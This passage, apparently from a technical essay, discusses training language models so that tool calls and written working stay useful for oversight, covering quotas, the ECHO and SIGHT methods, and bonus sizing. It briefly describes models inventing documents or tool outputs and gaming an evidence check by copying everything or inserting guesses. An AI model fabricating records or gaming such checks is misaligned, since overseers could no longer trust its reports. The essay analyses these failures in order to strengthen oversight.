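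Training a model on questions it can't answer without looking something up helps oversight because the records of its tool calls are more likely to contain real evidence. The model earns reward only when its calls supply the missing information, whereas a bonus for calling tools can reward empty calls.

However, if the questions are so hard that every rollout in a group fails, the group gives no signal. The questions also need to resemble those the model will face later. A model that has learned to zoom on crowded street scenes may sensibly skip zooming on a simple photograph, even when a person wants to see the crop.

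### Learning more from each attempt

Developers can also protect a behaviour by getting more information from each attempt, because a behaviour that improves more with each use has a smaller practice deficit.

#### Comparing both methods on the same question

Zhang and colleagues' quota also allows a fair comparison between short answers and long reasoning, since each makes up half of the responses to every question. Their training favours short answers only if the average reward for short answers, plus a small bonus, is higher than the averages for long reasoning and for the original model. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related scheme that samples answers in both modes and compares them within and between modes.

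Testing two methods on a single question gives little evidence about which is better. With eight responses per method and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Averaging over 100 questions reduces this to 2.5 points, but developers then learn only which method is better on average, not which questions need which method.

A paired comparison, like the corrections to tool credit, measures only how well each method works now, so it could make training abandon an improving behaviour sooner. Paired comparisons are therefore most useful while a quota or bonus protects the behaviour.

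#### Training on what the tool returned

In most training with tools, the model reads a tool's output but the update ignores it. Song and colleagues deliberately exclude retrieved documents from the update, because the model isn't supposed to write them. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, do the opposite. Their models work in a computer terminal, where they type commands and see the results. ECHO also trains the model to predict those results:

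total loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × error in predicting the terminal's output

With ECHO, a model can still learn from a failed rollout. If it runs a program that crashes, the update makes it better at predicting that such a program would crash, even if the rollout earns no reward. This matters because an 8-billion-parameter model often solved the task in fewer than 15% of its rollouts. ECHO needs no extra rollouts, since training already computes the model's predictions for every token.

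Shrivastava and colleagues compared ECHO to a warm start on about 15,000 demonstrations from a stronger model. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved on the first attempt.

| Training | 100 held-out tasks like those in training | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| GRPO | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| ECHO | 63.7% | 5.2% |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 63.5% | 7.6% |
| Demonstrations, then ECHO | 73.1% | 7.9% |

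ECHO did as well as the demonstrations on familiar tasks, but provided about half of their benefit on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that ECHO teaches a model how a terminal responds, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which command to try first. Models trained with ECHO did get much better at predicting the terminal's responses to a different model's commands, while those trained with ordinary GRPO barely improved.

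The ECHO experiments also included training on the terminal's output alone, with no reward for solving tasks. After rollouts with invalid calls were removed, this training raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on one set of Python tasks but lowered it by 3.9 points on another set. If such practice works reliably, a model could get better at using a tool even when using it earns less reward than answering directly. This is an inference, because a model can't fall back on answering directly in a terminal task, so the experiments don't test whether ECHO prevents a model from abandoning its tools.

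The weight on prediction has to stay small. At 0.1, performance stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless commands whose output was easy to predict, though the logs still recorded them accurately.

Prediction could also weaken oversight, because a model that can predict a command's output has less reason to run the command and has practised writing text that looks like real output. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report that their models invented results, but developers using this method should check for it, especially since Song and colleagues' models invented documents without any such practice.

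### Rewarding records that people can use

The remedies so far keep a behaviour in use, but its record can still become useless. Developers can instead reward the quality of the record. Yu and colleagues did this for written working, partly by rewarding reasoning that another model could use to get the answer, and accuracy didn't fall.

*SIGHT* rewards evidence in a similar way. The model copies useful-looking material from its search results into a marked section, and gets a reward of 0.2 if that section contains the right answer, even if its final answer is wrong. A person could then read a short extract instead of pages of search results. But the test only checks whether the answer appears in the section, so a model could pass by copying everything it found or by writing in its own guess. Checking that each extract appears in the search results would prevent invented evidence, and limiting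 the section's length would discourage copying everything.

Rewards like these depend on how well the automatic reader stands in for a person. A language model used as the reader may follow a compressed argument that people can't, or accept a confident but faulty one. Developers therefore need to test occasionally whether people who read the record catch more of the trained model's mistakes than people who see only its answer. If they don't, the reward is training the model to satisfy the automatic reader.

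### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on whether the behaviour earned less reward by chance, earns less only at first, or always earns less, and a developer can't tell which from ordinary training. They can find out with a protected run, which uses a quota to keep the behaviour in use and regularly scores attempts with and without it on the same questions. With success rates near 50%, about 800 attempts of each kind are enough to detect a difference of roughly five percentage points.

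If the behaviour does as well as its rival from the start, it needs protection only from bad luck. Larger samples, a lower learning rate or a small quota early in training should be enough.

If the overseeable behaviour starts behind, the developer has to estimate how quickly it is improving. Suppose the gap is 0.3 at first and 0.225 after 100 uses. At that rate it would close after 400 uses. Gains usually shrink with practice, so 400 is a minimum, and the practice deficit is at least 60. If 2,000 attempts remain, reserving one in eight for the behaviour would provide only 250 uses, which is too few, but reserving half would provide 1,000. If 20,000 attempts remain, reserving one in eight would be plenty. Those 20,000 would not be enough if the behaviour were left unprotected at a learning rate of 0.1, because it would then need about 22,000 attempts.

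This estimate is more useful for ruling a behaviour out than for proving that it will succeed. If gains never increase and the gap can't close within the remaining training at the current rate, the developer can stop. If the gap could close in time, the developer still has to continue training to see whether it does. The assumption that gains never increase can also be wrong. In the Pixel Reasoner experiment, tool use stayed level for about 150 steps before it rose, so a developer who judged the tool during that period might have given up too early.

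Once the behaviour has caught up, the developer should gradually remove the support and keep training, to test whether the behaviour holds its share without help. The test must run long enough to reveal a slow decline. In the two-method model with a learning rate of 0.1, a method that starts at 50% of attempts and is still 0.05 behind would fall only to 47% after 100 attempts, but to about 25% after 1,000. If the behaviour declines even though the two methods are equally accurate, the cause may be chance or a flaw in how training assigns credit, and a small permanent quota may be the least demanding remedy.

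#### When the behaviour never catches up

A behaviour that permanently lowers task reward needs a permanent bonus or a requirement to sustain it. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and a checkable method is right 55% of the time and a direct method 60%. A bonus for every use of the checkable method would have to exceed 0.05 to make it the better choice. A bonus given only when the method produces a right answer would have to exceed about 0.09. The smaller bonus also rewards wrong answers, so it gives the model less reason to use the method well.

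A permanent bonus can make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues varied the bonus that a 1.5-billion-parameter model received for skipping long reasoning. With no bonus, it skipped long reasoning on 0.2% of its attempts at AIME problems and got 34.8% right. With a bonus of 0.1, it skipped long reasoning on 83.5% and got 26.7% right. A bonus for checkable working could change a model's behaviour just as strongly, and could reduce accuracy in the same way if checkable working really were the worse method.

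A simpler remedy is to require every rollout to use the checkable method. Rollouts then can't score higher by skipping it, so training can't drop it in favour of direct answers. But a requirement guarantees only that a record exists, and the record may be as redundant as most of the extra crops in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Developers should therefore keep testing whether the record affects the answer, for example by replacing some crops with random ones. They should also accept slightly lower accuracy on some questions in exchange for answers that people can check.
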